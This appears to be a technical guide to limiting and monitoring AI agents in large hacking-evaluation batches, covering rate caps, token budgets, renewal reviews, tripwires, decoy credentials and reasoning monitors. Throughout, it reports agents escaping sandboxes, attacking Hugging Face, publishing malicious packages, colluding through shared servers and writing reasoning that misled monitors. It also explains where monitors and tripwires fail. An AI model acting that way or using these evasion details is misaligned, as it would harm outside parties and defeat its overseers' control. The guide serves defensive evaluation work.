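The batch-wide percentage can hide a single bad run. If 99 runs behave normally and one sends 60 forbidden requests in ten minutes, the percentage rises only to about 7.6%. Each run therefore needs its own breaker, which can be another token bucket. The run starts with 20 permits, gets one more every ten minutes, and uses one for each refused connection. When the bucket is empty, the run pauses. The run with 60 forbidden requests would pause after about three and a half minutes.

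A breaker should also trip when a target goes down. In Anthropic's third incident, the trouble began after the test environment shut down the target machine at its 24-hour limit. The model noticed at action 486, so a check on the target could have paused the run about 250 actions before the scan. Anthropic later replayed this point with an added instruction that the model could use a command to end the task, without penalty, if its environment had failed. The model used the command within four turns in every replay.

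After a breaker trips, a person should decide whether to restart. Software that manages traffic to AI models often recovers by itself. For example, NVIDIA describes a tool, Data Designer, that cuts its number of simultaneous requests by 25% when a server refuses one, waits, and then gradually increases the number again. This is a good way to handle an overloaded server, but after a possible boundary violation it would let the agents continue before anyone had looked at the cause.

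### What a rate cap lets through

A rate cap can't stop a single harmful request. In one of the other Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious package, and no practical cap would have blocked three uploads.

A rate cap also doesn't stop an agent that works slowly. The example run can send 43,260 requests a day without exceeding its rate. The attack on Hugging Face, at about five actions a minute in all, would have been far below the example batch cap of 300. Some of the activity also came from outside the sandboxes. Agents had a script on Hugging Face's own machines that collected new commands every five seconds, and a cap at OpenAI's boundary could not have slowed the commands the script ran there.

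A second bucket can reduce the daily total. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* recommends pairing a small bucket that limits short-term speed with a larger one that refills more slowly and limits the average. If the example run also had to draw on a bucket of 600 permits that refills at one every 20 seconds, it could send at most 4,920 requests a day. An agent that needed only a few dozen requests would stay within both limits, so the team would have to detect it in some other way.

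### Correcting for time spent waiting

Throttling can make a model look slower than it is. If a test scores how quickly the model finishes, or ends each run after a fixed time, part of the result reflects the cap.

Inspect's working time removes some of this distortion. According to UK AISI, it excludes waits for a free model connection or sandbox, failed model requests that Inspect retries, and pauses for human approval. But it includes all the time a sandbox command is running, even when a download inside that command is waiting for a permit. With some model providers, working time also includes retries, which can distort comparisons between models.

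The proxy should therefore log when each request started and stopped waiting for a permit. Overlapping waits count once, so ten downloads held up for the same minute add one minute. Suppose a run takes 50 minutes of clock time, including eight minutes waiting for the model provider and a separate 12 minutes in which at least one request was waiting for a permit. Inspect would report 42 minutes of working time. Subtracting the 12 minutes gives 30, which is too low if the agent did useful work while a background download waited. Without more detailed logs, the team can say only that the run needed between 30 and 42 minutes.

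For a closed network like the one in the example, the team can also measure the cap's effect directly by repeating a few dozen runs with a much looser cap. If the success rate or the finishing times change noticeably, the cap is too tight for the test. Allowing more clock time also helps, but the target has to stay up for as long as the run lasts, or the agent may have nothing legitimate to attack.

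### Rate caps for the 1,000 runs

Requests to the run's own target need a looser cap than requests to anything else, because some attacks work only after thousands of attempts and nobody else uses the target. A cap of one request every two seconds could make a solvable task impossible. The figures are again illustrative.

| What the cap covers | Permits when full | Refill | Most in 30 minutes | When the bucket is empty |
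| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run's requests to anything except its target | 60 | One every 2 seconds | 960 | Delay up to 100 requests and refuse the rest |
| The same requests from all runs together | 600 | 5 a second | 9,600 | Delay, serving the runs in turn |
| One run's requests to its own target | 2,000 | 20 a second | 38,000 | Delay |
| One run's refused connections | 20 | One every 10 minutes | 23 | Pause the run until someone has checked it |

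Every run in this batch has its own package servers, so the combined cap is mainly a backup in case another limit fails. If a configuration error opened the network, as happened in the Irregular tests, and someone stopped the batch within half an hour, the combined cap would limit all 100 active runs to a total of little more than the roughly 9,000 targets that one of Anthropic's runs scanned alone.

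## Letting long tasks finish

The token cap in the example batch stops about 20 runs that would have succeeded with a larger allowance. Raising the cap would let them finish, but it would also give hundreds of unsuccessful runs more time to go out of bounds.

### What more tokens buy

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for UK AISI. The token limit for each run ranged from 5 million to 100 million, depending on the benchmark. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of those runs they learned whether each answer was right, and in the rest they got only a neutral acknowledgement.

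| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Highest budget tested | Average gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the highest budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Most of the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | One or two of six |
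| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Some |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
| UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks | – | 50 million | – | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones (attack on a simulated company network) | – | 100 million | – | – | Three of five |

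Testers already allow large budgets on the two software benchmarks, so the gains there look negligible. UK AISI reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens. The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench also came over a short step, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens, and is steeper than the average rise on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

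The rise is steadier in cybersecurity. For UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the institute and Irregular ran older and newer models with up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. They found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older ones gained less. UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the main expense is repeating many tasks several times.

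*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau for attacks on two simulated networks. In the later data from McFadyen and colleagues, two of five models leveled off on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the ability to go further, and Claude Mythos Preview probably leveled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

UK AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. That would explain why HealthBench scores barely improved. It also means a team can't assume that a token budget copied from another field is generous.

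### Why newer models and longer tasks lose most

UK AISI compared the time a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, this minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time, though with wide variation. AISI's rule of thumb implies an even faster rise, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

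McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed and solved them more consistently on five. On four of the six, newer models also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, which should make a cap less of a problem. But the tasks that only newer models can solve tend to be harder and need more tokens. On these tasks, a cap can lower a newer model's score but not an older model's, because the older model would have failed anyway.

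This affects the time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates the human time for each task, runs the agent on it six times, and fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, because agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

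Suppose a model could solve 60% of eight-hour tasks with unlimited tokens, but a third of those successes need more tokens than the cap allows. Its measured success rate on these tasks would be 40%, so its horizon would appear to be under eight hours when it is actually longer. METR also limits tokens and time in its runs, and checks afterwards whether the token budget was large enough.

UK AISI measured the size of this effect in cybersecurity, using a stricter 80% horizon. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon of the most capable models from roughly two hours to 14. The trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. UK AISI also reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the suite's longest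 tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so the available tasks limited their measured horizons more than the budget did.

METR had the same trouble with its older tasks, and warned in May 2026 that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. If token needs keep growing in proportion, a team testing models at the edge of their ability will need about ten times the budget next year, minus any savings from newer, more efficient models.

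The horizon is a rough guide, however. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of under 2 to over 20 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons also apply mainly to work with checkable answers. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

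### Runs that a limit cuts short

A censored run is one cut off before it succeeded or gave up, and whether it counts as a failure depends on the question. A run that reaches a cap of 20.7 million tokens is a failure if the team is asking how often the model succeeds within that cap, but its outcome is unknown if the team is asking whether the model can do the task. If a server fault ends a run at 3 million tokens, the team can't use that run to answer either question.

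Suppose ten runs attempt the same task. Five succeed, after 2, 4, 6, 9 and 15 million tokens. Server faults end three others at 3, 5 and 8 million, and two reach the cap. The raw success rate is 50%, because it counts the other five runs as failures.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical statistics, uses each run for as long as it lasted. At every success, the team divides the number of successes at that point, d, by the number of runs still going just before it, n. The share of runs still unsolved after t tokens is then the product of all the terms up to t:

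S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

| Tokens (millions) | What happens | Runs still going just before | Estimated share still unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Success | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 3 | Cut off | 9 | 90% |
| 4 | Success | 8 | 90% × 7/8 = 79% |
| 5 | Cut off | 7 | 79% |
| 6 | Success | 6 | 79% × 5/6 = 66% |
| 8 | Cut off | 5 | 66% |
| 9 | Success | 4 | 66% × 3/4 = 49% |
| 15 | Success | 3 | 49% × 2/3 = 33% |
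| 20.7 | Two runs reach the cap | 2 | 33% |

The estimated success rate within the cap is therefore 67%, not 50%. With only ten runs, this estimate is very uncertain. A common method gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 95%.

The method assumes that runs cut short by faults had the same prospects as those that continued past the same point. In effect, it credits the three lost runs with 1.7 successes. That is reasonable for server faults, which affect good and bad runs alike. But if a reviewer had stopped the three because they were going in circles, and none would have succeeded, the true rate would be 50% and the estimate 17 points too high. If a monitor had instead stopped the three most inventive runs just before they succeeded, the true rate would be 80% and the estimate would be too low.

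If the agent gives up or submits a final wrong answer, the run's outcome is known, so the run is not censored and stays in the calculation as unsolved until the cap. Censoring such runs would inflate the result in the same way as stopping hopeless runs.

The estimate also can't cover anything beyond the cap. If every unsuccessful run continues to the same cap, the estimate equals the raw success rate. To learn what happens at 40 million tokens, a team has to let at least some runs go that far.

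METR faces a similar problem with the human attempts it uses to estimate how long tasks take. It leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But an attempt that fails after six hours is still some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, models' time horizons rose by 28–47%. The doubling time of those horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

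### When more budget stops paying

Irregular suggests judging a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget it is very high, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular saw this pattern on their difficult tasks, and UK AISI suggests using the low point to avoid overspending.

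For the example batch, the same calculation assumes, as before, that 400 of 1,000 runs would eventually succeed, the median success takes 4 million tokens, and a million tokens cost 50 cents.

| Cap per run | Successful runs | Cost per success | Cost of each success added since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 million | 176 | $9 | – |
| 9.3 million | 320 | $12 | $15 |
| 20.7 million | 380 | $19 | $61 |
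| 41.0 million | 396 | $34 | $385 |

Cost per success is lowest at about 3.4 million tokens, where the batch would miss more than half of the successes. That makes it a poor guide to the most a model can do, though it is a good guide to whether an attack would be worth an attacker's money. The last column is more useful for a capability test because the team can decide how much one more success is worth. A price of $385 may be cheap if that success reveals a dangerous ability that no other run has shown.

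A team could also spend the money on fresh attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget. At the highest budgets, splitting the budget raised the chance of at least one success by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench, but only by 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. Newer models benefited less, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with up to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but by less and less, and beyond a certain point starting new sessions helped more than extending an old one.

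### Whether long runs cause misconduct

OpenAI found that agents could be more likely to join the improvised message board and the attacks on Hugging Face when their tasks were harder and when they used more reasoning tokens. It had given agents a range of reasoning allowances, some far larger than those in its products. Taken at face value, the finding is a strong argument against the larger budgets that UK AISI recommends.

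But hard tasks also make runs longer, because an agent stops when it solves its task. Suppose that 780 of 1,000 runs have solvable tasks and finish within a few hours, while the other 220 have impossible tasks and continue for the full 24 hours. If a tenth of the agents with impossible tasks misbehave, and no others do, all 22 cases will be among the longest runs. A chart of misconduct by run length would show a steep rise, even if run length had no effect on the agents.

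Comparing agents with large and small reasoning allowances avoids this problem only if both groups had the same mix of tasks. Even then, reasoning effort changes how much a model thinks before each action as well as how long it continues. A longer run also has more chances to go wrong, even if the agent behaves no worse as time passes. With a constant 1% chance per hour, 6% of six-hour runs and 21% of 24-hour runs would go out of bounds. A study would have to find that the hourly rate rises during a run to show that length itself makes agents worse.

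The individual cases point more towards blocked tasks. In an Irregular test, an agent scanned thousands of outside addresses only after its target went offline. METR reports that the agents that looked for a way to cheat through OpenAI's package server usually had impossible tasks.

Length still mattered in that incident, partly because long runs affected short ones. The agent that started the main message board gave its research to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The new agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. A long run in such a batch can cause a short one to go wrong, so averages by run length may understate the risk of allowing even a few very long runs.

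The most plausible explanation is that a blocked task leads an agent to look for other routes, and a long run gives it time to find one. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning short or long budgets to solvable and impossible tasks in a sealed network, then counting how many times per hour the agent tries to cross a boundary. If the rate stayed flat on solvable tasks, a team could give those tasks long budgets with more confidence. Until then, it makes sense to remove broken tasks first and grant long budgets in stages.

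### Renewals

Under a renewal scheme, a run gets a moderate allowance and pauses at fixed points. At each pause, a reviewer checks its record and then extends the run, extends it with less access, or stops it. The checks also limit how long an agent can pursue a bad plan unseen. In the July incident, an agent discovered that it could write to part of the package server and sent its first message to other agents about seven hours later. During those hours it made several test entries on the server, which a reviewer checking at the time could have seen.

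The reviewer should check whether the task is still possible (for instance, whether the target is up) and whether the agent has made progress since the last pause or is repeating itself. The network logs show refused connections and attempts to write to services meant only for downloads. The reviewer should also read the agent's condensed notes, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that a mistake in such a summary shaped everything Mythos 5 did afterwards. If the notes are badly wrong, a fresh run is safer than an extension, and for some tasks it is also a better use of tokens.

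Nobody can read several million tokens in a few minutes, so reviewers will probably rely on summaries by other models. METR used such summaries in its investigation and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Reviewers should therefore read the network logs themselves, since these don't depend on anyone's account of what the agent did.

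Most of the runs that reach a late pause will never succeed. In the example batch, 600 runs would continue until a limit stopped them, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take 100 hours at every pause. McFadyen and colleagues automatically ended a run when an agent submitted three or more consecutive answers with the same meaning. On three of their benchmarks, this rule ended at least 92% of the unsolved runs. On TerminalBench, it ended about two-thirds of the runs without feedback, and the rest used up their budgets.

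Suppose a similar rule, applied to repeated actions, ends 400 of the 600 hopeless runs before they use 10 million tokens. The schedule could then look like this:

| Pause | Runs that reach it | Check | Reviewer hours | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million tokens or 12 hours | 272 | 5 minutes each: network logs, state of the target | 23 | Extend clean runs to 20.7 million; close the package servers to agents that have the tools they need |
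| 20.7 million tokens or 24 hours | 220 | 15 minutes each: the same, plus progress and notes | 55 | Extend the 60 most promising runs and 20 others, picked at random from those with clean records; stop the rest |
| 41 million tokens or 48 hours | 64 | 20 minutes each: how the run ended | 21 | Stop |

The counts assume that no run reaches a time limit first and no check finds misconduct. They also assume that the reviewers' 60 choices include all 20 runs that would still succeed, 16 of them before the last pause. In practice, reviewers will miss some of those 20.

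The 20 random extensions show how many successes the reviewers are missing. Stopping unpromising runs biases a Kaplan–Meier estimate, and the random group can be used to correct for this. But 20 is a small sample. Even if none of them succeeds, up to 14% of the 160 unpromising runs, or about 22, might still have succeeded if extended, at 95% confidence.

The schedule takes about 99 reviewer hours. The staged launch needs 11 days, and running the 80 extensions together at the end adds a twelfth, so the team needs a reviewer for a little over eight hours every day, weekends included. Extending 80 runs instead of all 220 saves at most 2.8 billion tokens, or about $1,400. That wouldn't pay for the 55 reviewer hours at the second pause, so the main reason for renewals has to be the safety check.

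A renewal must also raise the run's other limits. At 50 cents per million tokens, an extended run would hit its $15 cost limit at 30 million tokens. Waiting ten hours overnight for a reviewer would also use up ten of the run's 24 hours. Because UK AISI's Inspect ends a run at its token limit, the team has to set that limit at 41 million and trigger the earlier pauses separately.

Renewals don't prevent harm between pauses, so the network rules and rate caps have to. OpenAI's agents went from one Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours, which would almost fit between two pauses in this schedule.

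### What to publish about the limits

UK AISI has called for testers to publish their token, turn, cost and time limits, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped it too early. Some organisations do this, but not consistently. McFadyen and colleagues add that testers should report results over a range of budgets and compare models under the same rules. For the example batch, a useful report would include:

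- **Every limit and what it counts**, including any rate caps that slowed the runs.
- **Success rates at several budgets**, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 million tokens, with the number of runs behind each figure.
- **Whether the score was still rising at the cap.** McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap, and call the remaining growth weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. In the example, success rises from 33% to 38% between half the cap and the cap, which is a rate of 16 points per tenfold increase. Growth would not become weak by this standard until the cap reached nearly 90 million.
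- **How the runs ended:** how many succeeded, gave up, answered wrongly, reached each limit, met a technical fault, or stopped because a reviewer or an automatic rule ended them.
- **How the scoring treated repeated answers.** McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.
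- **The renewal rules**, including who made the decisions, how many runs got extensions, and how the randomly chosen ones turned out.
- **Out-of-bounds attempts by task and by hour of the run**, separately for tasks with and without a known solution. Few testers publish anything like this, and it would help settle whether long runs are dangerous in themselves.

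## Choosing and placing tripwires

In the renewal schedule for the example batch, an agent can work for 12 hours or more between checks. Tripwires cover those hours by reacting to events that the team has defined in advance.

The easiest events to use as tripwires are those that never happen when the agent behaves honestly, because a single occurrence is enough to act on. For example, a sealed sandbox should never receive a reply from an outside website. Most other events also happen in ordinary work, so the team has to set a threshold and accept some false alarms and misses.

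### Six things to watch

For the 1,000 hacking runs in the example, a set of tripwires might look like this:

| What it watches | Signal | Likely false alarms | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connections | A reply from any address outside the allowlist | Almost none | End the run and pause the batch |
| Connections | More refused connections than the run's allowance | Mistyped names, missing packages, programs that look for updates | Block each one; pause the run when the allowance runs out |
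| Decoy credentials | An attempt to log in with a planted password or key | An agent that tries every key it finds on its own target | Block the login and end the run |
| Privileges | A new administrator or account on a package server, or administrator access to the host machine | Maintenance by staff | End the run and pause the batch |
| Contact between runs | A write to a download-only service, or one run's data in another run's traffic | An agent saving notes for itself | Pause every run involved |
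| Volume | Far more requests or data than in the pilot | Large installations | Slow the run and notify someone |
| Reasoning and actions | A monitor's judgment that a step breaks the written scope | Permitted attacks on the run's own target | Block the step and end the run; if the case is doubtful, pause it |

A successful connection across the boundary needs a different response from a refused one, because only the successful one shows that the boundary failed. An agent in a hacking test has good reason to scan its own target, so a tripwire for scanning should fire only when the agent scans something else.

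Privileges are easier to monitor on machines that no agent should control than inside the sandbox, where agents often need administrator rights to install software. According to OpenAI, an agent created a permanent user account on the company's package server on 26 June, and responders found it on 5 July. Staff probably don't create many accounts on such a server, so an alarm on every new account could have gone off nine days earlier, with few false alarms before then. OpenAI has since started adding sensors to host machines to detect this kind of change.

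Contact between runs often starts unintentionally. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training, it found that agents had written notes into shared infrastructure as a form of memory or to test a system. Other agents found the notes and sometimes inferred that they could use the service to collaborate. An agent's first write to shared infrastructure should therefore trigger an alarm, even if no other agent has read it yet. Similar text in two runs is weak evidence of contact, because copies of one model working on the same task write much the same things. A team could instead put a unique random marker in each sandbox and search the other runs' traffic for it, though this would miss any message that omitted the marker.

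The alarm should also record what the runs sent each other. In one training run that contributed to OpenAI's research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A tripwire that only counted messages would have shown almost no change.

Unusual volume is the weakest of these signals because a large software installation can look like a data leak. It is still worth watching on approved connections, where the network rules let everything through. OpenAI is adding volume detection there, along with detection of intrusions and data leaving the environment.

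### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a honeytoken or canary, is a password or key that opens nothing and raises an alarm when someone uses it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a paper on detecting agents that leak credentials, gives a formula for how well decoys work. If an agent can see m real credentials and k decoys, can't tell them apart, and picks one at random, then:

chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

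β is the chance that the alarm fails to fire when the agent touches a decoy. With one real key, four decoys and a β of 5%, the chance that the first key the agent touches sets off the alarm is 76%. Nine decoys raise it to about 86%. If the team keeps all real credentials outside the sandbox (m = 0), even one decoy gives 95%.

The formula no longer holds if the agent can recognise the real key. An agent may spot decoys made from a template by their length or opening characters, so the paper's decoys come from statistical models of each credential format. The context can also reveal which key works. OpenAI's agents, for example, already had a working key for the package server where they built their first message board, so decoys would probably not have caught them.

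In hacking tests, using passwords found on the target is often part of the task, so the team should place decoy passwords outside the target, for instance on the package servers. The alarm should go off only when the agent tries to log in with a decoy, since an agent that searches every file will read the decoys too.

A related method protects the test result. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding random values in parts of the test environment that an honest agent has no reason to look at. If an agent's output contains one of these values, the agent has accessed something it shouldn't have, and its score doesn't count. This check comes too late to prevent harm, but it would flag a model that looked capable because it had read the scorer's files.

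The same paper describes how agents instructed to cheat systematically found weaknesses in harnesses, configuration files and scoring. A team can run a few such agents in a sealed sandbox before the batch, see where they go, and put decoys there.

### Monitors that read the run

Rules can detect a forbidden address, but they can't easily detect when an agent uses a permitted tool for a forbidden purpose. A team can check for such misuse by having another model read the run as it happens. Anthropic asks outside testers to monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, with either a model or a set of rules.

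In a hacking test, the monitor has to ignore the attacks that are part of the test. Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through the cyber filters it uses on its released models. The filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. When the filters scored only the model's actions, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run. As a tripwire, such a filter would stop nearly every legitimate hacking test.

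A looser monitor can miss the attack. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier checks proposed actions. The classifier is instructed not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise. It would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of those by an internal research model, whose attack on a real company looked much like a normal exercise. A general exemption for hacking is therefore too broad, so the monitor in the example batch should have the address of each run's target and treat an attack on any other address as a breach.

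Anthropic has built a real-time classifier for its own evaluations. It checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags a tool call the model proposes, the system blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Ending the task matters because an agent that is only blocked can try something else. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent sees why an action was refused and continues working. Anthropic resumed the Mythos 5 incident after such a block in a limited number of trials, and the model often tried similar actions and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company but continued to gather information.

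If a tripwire goes off by mistake even once, the team loses the run. Checking before every call also takes time: at two seconds a check, a run with 1,330 calls would take about 44 minutes longer. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but it built them after those incidents, so they have not yet been tested on an incident that their designers had not seen.

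Whether a monitor sees the model's reasoning can change what it flags. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the after-the-fact monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. In the internal research model's incident, by contrast, the monitor raised a flag only because the model had noticed the harm it had caused and written about it in its reasoning.

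*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research on a similar weakness, where monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. A sensible precaution is to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to react if either run raises an alarm. That would have caught both incidents.

OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had paid less attention to research workloads. It is now extending this monitoring to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check reasoning, actions and sequences of activity for signs of behaviour such as deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards.

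OpenAI says that its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents were back on the internet about three days before the breach and discussed their plans at length. But OpenAI made this judgment already knowing which activity mattered, and it gave no false-alarm rate. A fairer test would run the same system over every evaluation from those weeks and count the pages it would have sent.

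An earlier page would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on the one on 27 June. OpenAI's new rule to pause when in doubt may therefore matter as much as the better monitor.

### Why most alarms can be false

Bad runs are rare, so even an accurate tripwire can raise mostly false alarms. In its first review, Anthropic found six incident runs among 141,006. If a tripwire catches 90% of such runs, or 5.4 of the six on average, the share of its alarms that are real depends almost entirely on how often it fires on the other 141,000.

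| False-alarm rate per run | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,410 | 5.4 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 5.4 | 3.7% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 5.4 | 28% |
| 0.001% | 1.4 | 5.4 | 79% |

An alarm from the same tripwire is much more likely to be true where bad runs are common. At UK AISI in July, 10 of 122 runs went out of bounds. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include about 82 bad ones, and a tripwire with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would catch about 74 of them and raise about one false alarm. A team therefore can't use another team's experience to judge how far to trust an alarm unless the two run similar tests.

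A monitor that checks every action also has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one action in 100,000, and its errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm in about 1.3% of runs with 1,330 actions, or almost 1,900 out of 141,000 such runs. In practice errors tend to cluster in a few odd runs, so the number of runs with false alarms would probably be lower.

Most teams can't confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.001% by testing. They would need about 300,000 honest runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. A pilot of 150 honest runs without a false alarm shows only that the rate is below about 2%. A team that needs very few false alarms should therefore use tripwires that honest runs can't trigger.

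A tripwire can be practical even when few of its alarms are real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the example batch would lose only about one run in 1,000 to an automatic pause. Even for all 141,006 runs, reviewing about 146 alarms at ten minutes each would take about 24 hours.

The greater danger is that reviewers who see about 26 false alarms for every true one will start to dismiss them all. Anthropic's reviewers made a similar mistake with flawed training environments, and the company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It helps if the system pauses the run first and a person decides only whether it may resume, because the run then stays paused if reviewers ignore the alarm.

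### Combining signals

A second signal can remove many false alarms. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, a first scan for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Reading those at a minute each would take one person more than 70 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

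How much a second signal helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose two tripwires each catch 90% of bad runs and each fire on 1% of clean ones. Among the 141,006 runs:

| Rule | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tripwire alone | 1,410 | 5.4 | 0.4% |
| Both must fire, and their errors are independent | 14 | 4.9 | 26% |
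| Both must fire, but they share half their errors | 705 | 5.1 | 0.7% |
| Either may fire, and their errors are independent | 2,806 | 5.9 | 0.2% |

Requiring both tripwires to fire cuts false alarms by a factor of 100 if their errors are independent, but only by half if they share half their errors.

Tripwires often give false alarms together because one harmless fault can set off several of them. If a package is missing, the agent may set off three alarms by making many refused requests, downloading far more than usual while trying alternatives, and writing in its reasoning that it needs another route. Tripwires can also miss the same problem. Two monitors that read Mythos 5's reasoning might both have accepted its claim that the internet was simulated, while a network log would have shown the outside connections whatever the model wrote.

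A team can use records of earlier clean runs to measure how often two tripwires raise false alarms together. If each fires on 1% of 10,000 clean runs, both should fire on about one run by chance. If both fire on 50 runs, requiring both to fire only halves the number of false alarms.

Requiring two signals before stopping a run misses any bad run that triggers only one of them. A successful outside connection or a decoy login should be enough on its own to stop a run. Combining signals is more useful when each is weak evidence, such as high volume and a flag from a monitor.

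### Catching slow activity

The rate limits in the example batch pause a run when it uses up its 20 permits for refused connections, but the run regains six permits an hour. An agent that tries four forbidden connections an hour could therefore continue all day without a pause. To catch it, the team needs a test that adds up small excesses over time.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is such a test, and factories have long used it to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Every hour, the team adds the number of refused connections, x, to a running total S and subtracts a fixed allowance, k. The total can't fall below zero:

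new S = max(0, old S + x − k)

The alarm fires when S exceeds a threshold, h. The allowance should lie between the normal rate and the rate the team wants to catch. In the pilot, runs made about 60 requests an hour, of which 2% were refused, so the normal rate is 1.2 an hour. To catch an agent that makes about four, the team could set k at 2.5 and h at 8. In this example, the agent starts probing in the fourth hour:

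| Hour | Refused connections | Running total S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 10.0 (alarm) |

No single hour stands out, but the excess refusals add up, and the alarm fires after six hours of probing. If ordinary refusals arrive at random at the pilot's rate, fewer than one in 1,000 day-long clean runs should set it off. Refusals vary more than that in real runs because some tasks need unusual packages, so the team should check the settings against the pilot's records.

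An agent can still stay below the allowance. At two refused connections an hour, it could make 48 attempts a day, and S would usually fall back towards zero. A smaller k would catch slower activity but cause more false alarms unless the team increased h, which would delay detection.

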